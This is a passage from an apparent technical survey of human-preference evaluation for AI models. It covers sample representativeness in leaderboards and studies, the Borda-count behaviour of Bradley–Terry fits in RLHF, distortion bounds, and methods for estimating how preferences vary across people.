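The study's target population was people who use generative AI, rather than the general public. Even with paid recruitment, the researchers couldn't get a sample that matched it. In India, 69% of participants were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and in France they made up only 8% of the sample. Participants needed some English to follow the instructions, which probably excluded many people with less education.

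The researchers dealt with this by selecting a balanced subset of 2,215 people, matched on age, gender and ethnicity but not on education. A subset is simpler to use than reweighting, but it leaves out the choices of nearly 1,400 people. With either method, the older people who managed to use the software may not be typical of their age group.

### Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes during ordinary use. Scale AI gives the people who do data work for it free access to a chat application with many models. Occasionally, the application offers a second answer from another model and asks which is better, but the user can skip the question. Janie Gu, a product manager, told Bloomberg that Scale AI doesn't pay for the votes (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

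This design has clear advantages. Voters are working on real tasks, Scale AI checks their identity, and no small group of frequent voters dominates the results, since people who cast fewer than 20 votes each supply 95.3% of the total. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) also promises "representative rankings" based on users from more than 100 countries.

A diverse sample can still be unrepresentative of the public. Showdown's users have a median age of 31, 88.6% have a college education, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. The technical report describes adjustments for the length, formatting and loading time of answers, but none for who voted. The overall ranking therefore reflects the preferences of Scale AI's contributors, who may be a good stand-in for young professionals but not for the public.

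| | HUMAINE | PRISM | Community Alignment | Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | About 24,000 | 27,172 | 233,319 | 108,176 by November 2025 |
| Choices per person | About 1 | Median 19 | Median 67 | Usually 3 or fewer |
| Answers to choose from | 2 | Up to 4 | 4 | 2 |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts | 1 |
| Correction for who took part | Reweighting | Balanced subset of 473 people | Balanced subset of 2,215 people | None described |

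Gu reports that ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, while Gemini tied with ChatGPT and Claude for first place among those over 50. This is weak evidence for HUMAINE's finding that Gemini does better with older people, because Showdown ranks a model below another only when their intervals don't overlap. Smaller groups have wider intervals and so produce more ties for first place. In a ranking that Scale AI published in early 2026, one of the two leaders had 8,508 votes, enough for an interval of about 7 points on either side. If 7.4% of those votes came from people over 55, the interval for that group would be about 27 points on either side. Gemini also tied for first place in Africa and Oceania, the two regions with the fewest users apart from Antarctica. Gemini may be more popular with these groups, but their small size could also explain the ties.

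### People who judge images

Images need little translation, so they are easier to show to people around the world. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, collected more than 2 million votes on images from four models, cast by 144,292 people in 145 countries. Voters saw the questions in their own language in mobile apps, in sessions of about 12 to 15 seconds. Both researchers work for Rapidata, the company that supplied the voters.

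The study calls its benchmark "truly representative", but Africans were overrepresented among its voters and people in Asia and North America were underrepresented. It suggests that the extra European voters partly make up for the missing North Americans because the two regions are culturally close, an assumption that could be tested by comparing votes from the two regions. The study collected 26 votes on each pair of images from a wide range of people but reported only one ranking for everyone, so it doesn't show whether their tastes differed. Flux.1, the top-ranked model, would be expected to win 58% of votes on general preference against the lowest-ranked, Stable Diffusion, so some groups could easily have a different favourite.

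The choice of judges matters more when they are rating harm. An image can insult or stereotype people who never asked for it, and the person who wrote the prompt may not notice. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces DIVE, a data set in which people from different demographic groups judged whether generated images were harmful. Other raters judged the images against a written safety policy. On questions of bias, Black participants' ratings were closer to the policy raters' than other groups' ratings were. Latino participants disagreed more about sexually explicit or otherwise graphic content.

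DIVE recorded no demographic information about the policy raters, so its data can't show whether their disagreements with the other participants came from their training or their own background. Harm ratings also measure something different from votes on which image is better. A striking image could win most votes and still offend the people it depicts, so an evaluator who wants to protect them has to ask them about harm directly.

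### How much demographic groups explain

Two people of the same age can want very different things from a chatbot, so one might doubt that demographic groups are worth measuring. In the reweighting example, the gap between younger and older people is 25 points, which is large. But when the target population divides evenly between A and B, age explains only

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25² / 0.25 = 6%

of the variance in individual votes. Knowing a voter's age would raise the chance of guessing their vote correctly from 50% to 62%.

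Some of the remaining 94% comes from people's inconsistency rather than from differences between them. If each person repeats a choice 68% of the time, as in the three-day study, stable differences between people would account for 36% of the variance, and age would explain a sixth of those differences. A group difference that explains little of the variance in votes can therefore be more important than it looks.

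Measured effects are often much smaller than in this example. Gu and colleagues found that a voter's profession helps to predict their votes on Showdown, by more than chance could plausibly explain. If their test used all 108,176 votes, the gain beyond chance was about 0.0012 bits per vote, roughly the same as the loss Xing estimated from giving each model one score. A typical effect of that size would move an even split to about 52 to 48. Adjusting for prompt topic roughly halved the gain, so part of the difference between professions comes from what people ask about. Differences can be larger in particular fields than in broad averages. On coding questions, software engineers favoured Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more than other users did.

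Nationality explained little of the variation in preferences in the YouGov survey, but the survey used everyday requests, and nationality might matter more for questions about religion or politics. HUMAINE's rank shifts can't be used to work out how much of the variation between individuals age explains, because a model can move several places when votes hardly change. Arena's top models are so close together that a shift from 50% to 52% of the vote could move one of them four or five places. Age could therefore change the order of the models even if it poorly predicts any one person's vote.

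Whether reweighting is worthwhile depends on how large the gap between groups is and how skewed the sample is. In the example, reweighting cut the share of younger people from 80% to 40%. With a 25-point gap between younger and older people, that moved A's result by 10 points. With a 2-point gap, it would have moved the result by only 0.8 points, less than the sampling error in most comparisons between two models. An evaluator can check the gap in a small sample before paying for a large balanced one.

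An age group's favourite model can be the wrong choice for many of its members. If a company gave everyone their age group's favourite, older people would get B, but 40% of them would have preferred A.

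## When the spread of judgements matters more than the average

A company that gives everyone the same model will disappoint some users, whichever model it chooses. If it picks the more popular of two models, it disappoints as few people as possible, but it doesn't find out how much each of them loses. The argument for looking at the whole preference distribution has four premises and a conclusion:

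1. People differ in lasting ways in what they want from a model.
2. A vote records which option someone prefers, but not how strongly.
3. A single score per option therefore has to combine conflicting votes by some rule.
4. That rule can favour an option that serves some people badly.
5. A choice between options may therefore require the preference distribution as well as the average.

### Lasting differences between people

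People often contradict themselves, as the three-day study found, so much of their disagreement may be noise that an evaluator should average away.

That objection is good when the options are two nearly identical recipes, but poor when people's circumstances differ, because a student who can't afford college will still need financial help three days later. The argument therefore applies only where people differ in lasting ways, and an evaluator has to check whether they do.

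*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data used to fit the scores. A voter's income is hidden context on a site with anonymous votes. So are the instructions the voter followed, if the evaluator mixes votes collected under different instructions.

### The Pell Grant example

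Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they prefer answers that mention the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Low-income students then miss information that could determine whether they can afford college.

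Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about a grant they can't get. The other 20% gain 20 units.

| Users | Share | Change in utility | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | −1 | Against |
| Low-income | 20% | +20 | For |
| All | 100% | +3.2 on average | 20% for |

The average change is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so mentioning the grant makes users better off on average, but it loses the vote 80 to 20. On Arena's scale, a Bradley–Terry fit would put answers that mention the grant 241 points below those that don't.

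If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average change would be −0.4 and leaving the grant out would be the better choice, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always rank options by average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited votes.

One could object that votes do reveal something about strength, because people hesitate more when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that they do. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person votes according to their own Bradley–Terry formula:

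P(a person chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u(x) is the person's utility for x, and β describes how consistently people vote. If people choose the worst possible option over the best 1% of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.6.

This assumption reverses the result of the Pell Grant vote. Suppose low-income students gain 1 and high-income students lose 0.05, which keeps the ratio at 20 to 1. Low-income students then vote for the information 99% of the time. High-income students lose so little that they still vote for it 44% of the time. The information wins with 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 44% = 55% of the vote.

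The objection therefore depends on whether people with little at stake vote almost at random. In the three-day study, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Someone who finds a paragraph about grants only mildly annoying can still vote against it every time. If high-income students voted against it 70% of the time instead of 56%, the paragraph would lose with 44% of the vote.

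### The voting rule inside a Bradley–Terry fit

Bradley–Terry scores are meant to estimate how good each option is, but when votes conflict, fitting the scores also settles the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it does so by the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

Their theorem assumes that every pair of options is equally likely to come up, that the number of votes is unlimited, and that each option can receive any score. Option a then has a higher Bradley–Terry score than option b if and only if it has a higher Borda count, which is an option's average vote share against the other options. This holds whatever the hidden context is.

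Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the vote share that the scores predict for each option, averaged over its opponents, equals the share it actually received:

Borda count of a = average over all options j of 1 / (1 + e^(−(sₐ − sⱼ)))

The average counts option a's comparison with itself as a tie. With the fitted scores sⱼ held fixed, the right-hand side is a function of sₐ that is the same for every option and always increases, so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo. Early versions assumed that the votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula, but the theorem doesn't need that assumption.

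The theorem also matters for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a preference model to people's choices, then train a language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If the preference model ranks answers by Borda count, the language model learns to give answers with a high Borda count.

A small example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows what this rule favours. Five people rank three colours.

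| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Red | Green | Blue |
| Three people | Blue | Red | Green |

If each person votes once on each pair, red wins 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first, although three of the five people like blue best.

This can be a sensible result, though the paper calls it counterintuitive. Red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. Suppose the three who prefer blue give it a utility of 10 and red 9, and the other two give red 10 and blue 0. Red then averages 9.4 and blue 6. But if the three give red 1 and the other two give blue 8, the votes stay the same, while blue averages 9.2 and red 4.6.

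Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring options that many people find acceptable over options with deep support from fewer people. Critics complain that this rewards bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the Borda count may help to explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average". This is plausible, but deliberate safety training could also make answers bland.

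The result can also depend on an option that nobody ranks first. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Green helps red because all five people prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green. Adding a weak model to a leaderboard can therefore reverse the order of two stronger ones, even if no voter changes their mind.

The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. In the earlier example adapted from Xing, A beat both B and C by 60 to 40, but B came first because it beat C by 88 to 12. If the site had collected 10 votes between B and C instead of 100, with the same split, A would have come first. Arena shows some models much more often than others, so its ranking may not match a Borda count that weights every opponent equally.

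An evaluator can avoid some of these effects by choosing a different rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This gives the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat. Blue beats both other colours, so it would come first. But the rule treats a win by 51 to 49 like a win by 99 to 1, and it would also leave out the Pell Grant. A different rule changes which disagreements the ranking gets wrong, but it doesn't add the missing information about strength.

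### A reason to vote dishonestly

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose two of the three people who like blue best prefer red to green but vote for green over red. Blue now wins with 6 votes, against 5 for red and 4 for green, so these two people get their favourite colour.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no judge can expect a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other judges do. A method based on the Borda count is not strategyproof.

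An incentive to misreport judgements doesn't show that people do so. Someone who casts one vote on Arena has little to gain from misreporting, because they have almost no influence on the ranking and don't know which models they are comparing. An organised group has more to gain if its judgements will determine how a chatbot answers political questions. Asking people how strongly they feel wouldn't prevent misreporting, because they could exaggerate.

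### How much average utility a ranking can lose

If every rule disappoints someone, it helps to know how much harm a rule can do. Gölz and colleagues measure this by the rule's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility of the option the rule chooses. A distortion of 2 means the chosen option might give people only half the average utility they could have had.

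They use the model described above, with utilities between 0 and 1 and votes that become more consistent as more is at stake. They prove that if each person votes once, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. With β at 4.6, D is about 2.34, so no rule can guarantee more than about 43% of the best possible average utility.

An example based on their proof shows why. Suppose 18.7% of people get a utility of 1 from option A and 0 from every other option. Everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the other options. When A is compared with any other option, the minority choose A 99% of the time and the majority choose it 39% of the time, so A gets half the votes. Votes between any two of the other options also split evenly. A's average utility is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for each of the others, but the votes don't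 distinguish A from them.

The vote does not show A's advantage because each person's influence on it is limited. The majority's gap of 0.1 moves their votes 11 points from an even split. The minority's gap is ten times as large but moves their votes only 49 points, because nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues found that a rule called maximal lotteries achieves the best possible guarantee. It picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would win more than half of the votes against the pick on average. In the earlier cycle of three voters, it would pick each model a third of the time. This is awkward for a leaderboard because readers usually want to know which model comes first.

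Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of the Borda count is at most D². In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved that it is also at most 2D when every rival counts equally, which is a tighter limit if D is above 2. They proved the 2D limit for the Copeland rule too. The table shows how the limits vary with how consistently people vote, and gives the smaller limit for the Borda count.

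| Chance of choosing the worst possible option over the best | β | Distortion that no rule can avoid | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 6.92 |

The worst case gets worse as voters become more consistent, because votes show the strength of a preference only through hesitation. If people never hesitated, the Borda count's distortion would have no limit. For example, the low-income students could gain 2,000 units instead of 20 and still lose the vote by 80 to 20.

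Asking people only for their favourite option is often much worse than asking them to compare pairs. Alipour and Goyal show that the distortion from asking only for favourites can grow with the number of options, because supporters of similar options split their votes. This gives some support to pairwise comparison, even though it doesn't record how strongly people prefer one option to another.

Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Arena and conclude that its top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another model, and that for some ways of choosing pairs the gap could be unlimited. These are worst cases, with populations chosen to make the ranking rule fail, so they don't show how much average utility Arena's ranking actually loses. Finding that out would require measuring its voters' utilities.

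The results for training are more disputed. Developers usually limit how far RLHF can move a language model from its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can grow exponentially with β under this limit. In their example, most comparisons involve an answer that the language model almost never gives. The fitted scores match the votes on that answer well but put two more common answers in the wrong order, and the limit forces training to choose between those two. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, compares whole models instead of fitting scores, and its distortion never exceeds D.

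Haghtalab, one of the three researchers, later co-wrote a more favourable analysis of RLHF, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. They study a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores and call it "a decent utilitarian aligner". They focus on the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the language model gives before RLHF. The exponential result is therefore better evidence against collecting votes on unrepresentative answers than against RLHF in general.

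### Ignoring a unanimous preference

Distortion depends on a model of utility, which some people will reject. One can also judge a rule by whether it follows basic principles that involve only rankings. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, consider two:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers a to b, the result ranks a above b.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result is that ranking.

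A leaderboard can give each model any score, but a preference model must also score answers that nobody has judged. Ge and colleagues assume that the model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and that each person ranks answers using their own weights. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit can then violate both principles, even with complete rankings from everyone. The proof covers a wide class of similar methods, so a small change to the formula wouldn't prevent this.

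This example uses the structure of their proof. Six answers form three nearly identical pairs, with detail and accuracy measured relative to C1. A 60% majority give accuracy three times as much weight as detail, while the other 40% care only about having less detail.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
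| A2 | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B2 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers C2 to C1, the majority because it is slightly more accurate and the minority because it is slightly less detailed. But the fit ranks C1 higher. It gives detail a weight of about 0.22 and accuracy about 0.09, because those weights best explain the votes between very different answers. A wrong prediction about C1 and C2 adds little to the loss by comparison. The result also violates majority consistency, since the fit could have returned the majority's ranking but returned a different one.

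This is a serious flaw in principle, but the example depends on two answers that barely differ, so the mistake is small. Real preference models can also learn which features to use, whereas Ge and colleagues keep the features fixed. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they didn't try to outperform existing RLHF methods.

An ordinary leaderboard, with a free score for each model and equal numbers of votes on each pair, doesn't ignore unanimous preferences in this way. It ranks models by Borda count, which satisfies Pareto optimality, as Ge and colleagues note. The Borda count can still overrule majorities, as it did with the colours.

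*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF respects majorities if only one person judges each pair. With one judge per pair, the "majority" is whatever that person chose, so the finding doesn't guarantee that the ranking agrees with most people in the population.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both principles. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some set of weights could put there and chooses the one that beats the most rivals. It never puts an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. To use the rule, a developer needs several people's judgements of the same answers, to determine which answer the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous.

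### When an average is enough

An average has practical advantages. It needs only one anonymous vote per person, while separate results for five groups need about five times as many votes for the same precision. It also stayed stable when the votes in the study of advertising in chatbot answers were split into random halves. A developer that can offer only one default model needs a single answer, which a distribution doesn't provide.

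The average is also enough to choose between models when groups prefer the same one. If 60% of younger people and 55% of older people prefer model A to model B, then A wins however the two groups are weighted. A developer might still want to know about the people who prefer B.

They work well when the stakes are even, too. Suppose a fraction p of people prefer an option and gain g each on average, while the others lose l each. The option has the higher average utility if

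p × g > (1 − p) × l

If a share p of people prefer one option and the rest prefer another, the first option is better on average when its supporters' average gain is more than (1 − p)/p times its opponents' average loss. When the average gain and loss are equal, this condition holds only if p is more than half, so the majority's choice is also the best on average.

| Vote share of the option | Ratio of gain to loss above which it is better on average |
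|---|---|
| 45% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 19 |

An 80–20 vote between two metaphors about time is good evidence of which is better on average, because it is hard to imagine the minority caring four times as much as the majority. The same vote is weaker evidence for a chatbot that gives advice on money or health, where it is easy to imagine the outcome mattering 20 times as much to one group as to the other.

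Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for any number of options. Bradley–Terry scores rank options by average utility if people's departures from each option's average are independent across options and follow the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. Random slips and ordinary differences in taste may roughly meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant example does not. Answers that mention the grant are 4.2 units below their average utility for most users and 16.8 above it for the rest, while answers without it have the same utility for everyone.

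### Using the distribution

A decision-maker who knows that people disagree still has to decide what to do about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". For example, a few users might care intensely about getting instructions for hurting someone. The decision-maker also has to choose, on grounds other than votes, between raising average utility and protecting the people who would lose most.

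The distribution is most useful when it suggests a better option. If the chatbot asks students about their family's income, it can mention the Pell Grant only to those who may qualify. The average gain rises from 3.2 to 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, and nobody loses anything. The averages for the original two options would not have shown this possibility. A leaderboard can likewise recommend several models. Local stability is one test of whether the list leaves out a model that a large group of users would prefer.

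Even a distribution of votes shows only which output each person prefers, not by how much. It would show that 20% of students want the information, and perhaps that they have low incomes, but not whether they gain 2 units or 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of utilities for each output, but it also has to work from votes.

Repeated votes from the same person could supply some of the missing information. In the example where 18.7% of people favour A, those people choose A 99 times out of 100, while the rest reject it only 61 times out of 100. This difference would show only if each person voted many times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repetitions an evaluator needs to rank models by average utility.

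The obvious method estimates each person's utilities from their repeated votes, limits the estimates to the possible range and averages them. The number of repetitions it needs grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models, so halving the gap quadruples the number. When a person has the strongest possible preference, chance can make the estimate too low but never too high, and adding more people doesn't remove this error.

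Aiyer and Shao found better methods, for which halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repetitions, and proved that no method can do fundamentally better. One of them estimates the difference in utility from a person's w wins for one option in d votes as

(H(w) − H(d − w)) / β

where H(w) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w and H(0) = 0. Unlike the logarithm of the odds, this stays finite when someone makes the same choice every time.

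Even so, this method may need an unrealistic number of votes. For a person who chooses the better option 99% of the time, the true difference is 1, but this formula would give an average estimate of 0.61 after ten repetitions and 0.95 after 100. Aiyer and Shao's other methods may need fewer, but Arena is far from collecting even ten. They cite a data set from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three per user, and users rarely judged the same thing more than once.

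The calculation also assumes that repeated votes are independent, although people remember what they chose, and that β is known and the same for everyone. Treating β as the same for everyone makes careless voters look indifferent and decisive voters look as if they have a lot at stake, and more votes can't correct this. The developer of the college chatbot would learn more about the value of the information by finding out how many students applied for the grant after reading about it, and how many of those could then afford to enrol.

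## Estimating a preference distribution from votes

Suppose every member of a population ranks three answers, A, B and C. In a polarised population, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favourite. In a mixed population, all six possible orders are equally common, so B is the favourite of a third of the people. Every pair of answers splits the vote 50–50 in both populations, so an evaluator who collects one anonymous pairwise vote per person can't tell the populations apart, even with millions of votes.

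A second vote from each person, between B and C, distinguishes the two populations. In the polarised population, everyone who prefers A to B has the order A–B–C, so they all prefer B to C. In the mixed population, the people who prefer A to B divide evenly between A–B–C, A–C–B and C–A–B, so only a third of them prefer B to C.

| | Polarised population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| A's vote share against B | 50% | 50% |
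| B's vote share against C | 50% | 50% |
| A's vote share against C | 50% | 50% |
| B's vote share against C among people who prefer A to B | 100% | 33% |
| People who choose B as the best of the three | 0% | 33% |

The evaluator only has to record that the same person cast both votes. Showing each person all three answers and asking for the best one would also work.

### What pairwise votes leave undetermined

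Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that people's utilities for a set of options follow a joint bell curve. Each option i has an average utility μᵢ and a variance σᵢᵢ, and each pair has a covariance σᵢⱼ, which is positive if people who like i more than average also tend to like j more than average. The vote share of i against j is then

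P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢᵢ + σⱼⱼ − 2σᵢⱼ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If all the averages are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the covariances are. The theorem covers unequal averages too. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and covariances produce exactly the same vote shares. Counting the unknowns shows why. For three options, the bell curve has four adjustable numbers once the evaluator has fixed a zero point and a unit, but there are only three vote shares to fit.

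Best-of-three choices supply the missing information, because they give the share of people with each complete order:

P(i, then j, then k) = P(j beats k) − P(j is the best of the three)

In the polarised population, the share with the order A, B, C is 50% − 0% = 50%. In the mixed population, it is 50% − 33% = 17%, or one in six. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these shares determine all the averages and covariances of the utilities, apart from the scale's zero point and unit. Two votes by the same person, first on A and B and then on B and C, give the same shares if their utilities don't change between votes.

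Their method needs roughly on the order of n²/ε² three-way observations, where n is the number of options and ε is the acceptable error, and they prove that no method can improve much on this growth. But their guarantee also divides by the share of people with the rarest order, raised to the 24th power, so it doesn't provide a realistic vote budget. A best-of-three choice also records one person's preference at only one moment. The choices of someone in the mood for short answers today will show the same correlations as those of someone who always wants them, and only repeated choices could distinguish the two.

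Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how much the correlations help predict choices. They used a person's ranking of four options to predict which of two other options that person would prefer.

| Data | One score per option | Correlated utilities, fitted to pairs | Correlated utilities, fitted to best-of-three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages and strong correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
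| Sushi, with complete rankings | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Most-rated Netflix films | 61% | 56% | 61% |

The simulation agrees with the theorem, but in these tests on real preferences, knowing someone's other preferences added at most two points. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this small gain to some options being much more popular than others. Fitting correlations to pairs gave worse results than ignoring correlations, because the fit produced spurious ones.

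The correlations were more useful for choosing several options at once. The best menu of two was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna when each kind of sushi had a single score, but tuna and sea urchin when correlations were included. Largely the same people like both kinds of tuna, whereas opinion on sea urchin is sharply divided and the people who love it tend to care less for tuna. More people found their favourite on menus of two or three chosen using correlations.

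None of these data sets contains output from generative models, but judgements of chatbots show signs of similar correlations. In PRISM, people rated two to four answers on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues found that when someone rated one answer higher than expected, they tended to rate an answer from another version of the same model higher too. The correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Some of the correlation may come from the prompts, since two versions of a model are often good at the same things.

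Arena shows voters only two answers at a time, so it is hard to estimate correlations from its votes. Using the votes alone, the formula with correlated impressions predicted the 2023–2024 votes less well than Bakshi and colleagues' simple correction. It did as well as the correction once they added facts about model families.

An estimate of the preference distribution likewise needs either more information about each vote or an assumption that takes its place.

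| Method | What the evaluator must have | What the method estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several votes on the same pair | A vote share for each pair |
| Group adjustments | Each voter's group | Scores for each group |
| Hidden types | Many votes from each voter | Several sets of scores, and how many people each one fits |
| Models of individual judges | Several votes from each voter, or facts about them | Scores for each person |
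| Distributional preference learning | Anonymous votes | A spread of utilities for each output |

### Soft labels

Developers often train a preference model on the majority's choice for each pair. If 60 people choose A and 40 choose B, the training data then contain only the fact that A won. A soft label keeps the vote share, 0.6. For a vote share q and a predicted share p, the usual training loss is

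loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. With a soft label, training therefore moves the prediction towards 60%, whereas the majority label moves it towards 100%. Entering the 100 votes separately has the same effect as a soft label, so the method helps only developers who would otherwise have discarded the minority's votes.

A soft label needs enough votes to estimate the preference share accurately. If 60% of people prefer A and an evaluator asks four of them, as in MultiPref, all four will agree about 16% of the time. With 25 judges per pair, the standard error of the estimated share is still about 10 percentage points. Soft labels also describe each pair separately, so the polarised and mixed populations would produce identical labels. A preference model that gives each output a single score may also fail to reproduce the vote shares.

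### A single judge who likes several things

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, ask what a preference model estimates when it fits votes in this way. They imagine one judge with a probability distribution p over all possible outputs, which is high for outputs the judge would like to see. The judge chooses between two outputs by the rule

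P(a over b) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with p(a) as the strength of a. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if the judge follows this rule and every pair can come up, the optimal score for an output a is ln p(a) plus a constant. Training a preference model is then a form of density estimation, which means working out a distribution from data. A language model that produced outputs with probability proportional to e^score would match the judge's distribution.

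This distribution describes one judge's taste rather than the spread of opinion between people. Dumoulin and colleagues show that the estimate can fail when votes from different judges are treated as one judge's. They simulated a judge who enjoys both iced and hot coffee but nothing in between, and a small neural network recovered both peaks from 32,768 comparisons of coffees at random temperatures. They then simulated two judges, one who likes only iced coffee and one who likes only hot, without recording who cast each vote. The fitted distribution missed both peaks and favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither judge enjoys.

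Lukewarm coffee does well because each judge prefers it to the other's favourite. The iced-coffee drinker ranks the options iced, lukewarm, hot, and the hot-coffee drinker ranks them hot, lukewarm, iced, just as in the polarised population. If the two cast equally many votes, all three options would get the same score. A machine that chose drinks according to these scores would serve lukewarm coffee a third of the time. The judge who likes both extremes would vote against lukewarm coffee in both comparisons, so it would get a low score.

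Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the test with language models, using preferences about sentence length. One simulated judge liked sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and another liked sentences of 30 to 50. A model trained on their pooled votes wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either judge's own model did. A model trained on the votes of a single simulated judge who liked both short and long sentences wrote both kinds.

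The results depend on the rule people are assumed to follow when choosing. The probability of a sentence is a product of one factor per token, so longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities. Under the plain rule, a simulated judge whose preferences came from long sentences would choose a short sentence over a long one 97% of the time. Adjusting the rule for length reduced this to 5%, so Dumoulin and colleagues used the adjusted rule in the sentence experiment.

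In the coffee simulation, a model designed for two judges separated their tastes even without data on who cast each vote. The same approach failed in the sentence experiment. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) extends the density view with more flexible estimators and reports that they represent human beliefs better than recent alternatives. But a better estimate of a single distribution doesn't by itself separate two judges whose votes have been pooled.

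### Scores with group adjustments

If the evaluator knows which group each voter belongs to, they can fit separate scores for each group. With few votes per group, these scores mostly reflect chance. A hierarchical Bradley–Terry model instead gives option i in group g the score

sᵢ + aᵢg

where sᵢ is the overall score and aᵢg is an adjustment for the group. The model assumes that the adjustments follow a bell curve centred on zero, so it needs strong evidence before it estimates a large one. HUMAINE's ranking comes from a model of this general kind.

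Suppose people as a whole divide evenly between A and B, but 60% of the votes from one group are for A. The group's log-odds are then 0.41 above the overall value. If τ is the typical size of such differences between groups and e is the standard error of this group's log-odds, the best estimate is

adjustment = observed difference × τ² / (τ² + e²)

Let τ be 0.2, which means that a typical group leans about 55 to 45 one way or the other.

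| Votes from the group | Observed share for A | Estimated share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 59% |

An evaluator can also estimate τ from the votes. If groups differ no more than chance would produce, the estimate will be near zero, and so will the adjustments. This prevents the evaluator from reporting, on the basis of a few chance votes, that a small group has a different favourite.

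The disadvantage is that a small group with unusual tastes looks more ordinary than it is. If 60% of that group prefer A, the estimate from ten votes is nine percentage points too low. It improves only when more members of the group vote.

The method also can't represent disagreement that doesn't follow the recorded groups. In the polarised population, it works if one camp is young and the other is old. But if each age group contains both camps in equal numbers, every group splits 50–50 on every pair, all the adjustments are zero, and the result looks as if everyone were indifferent.

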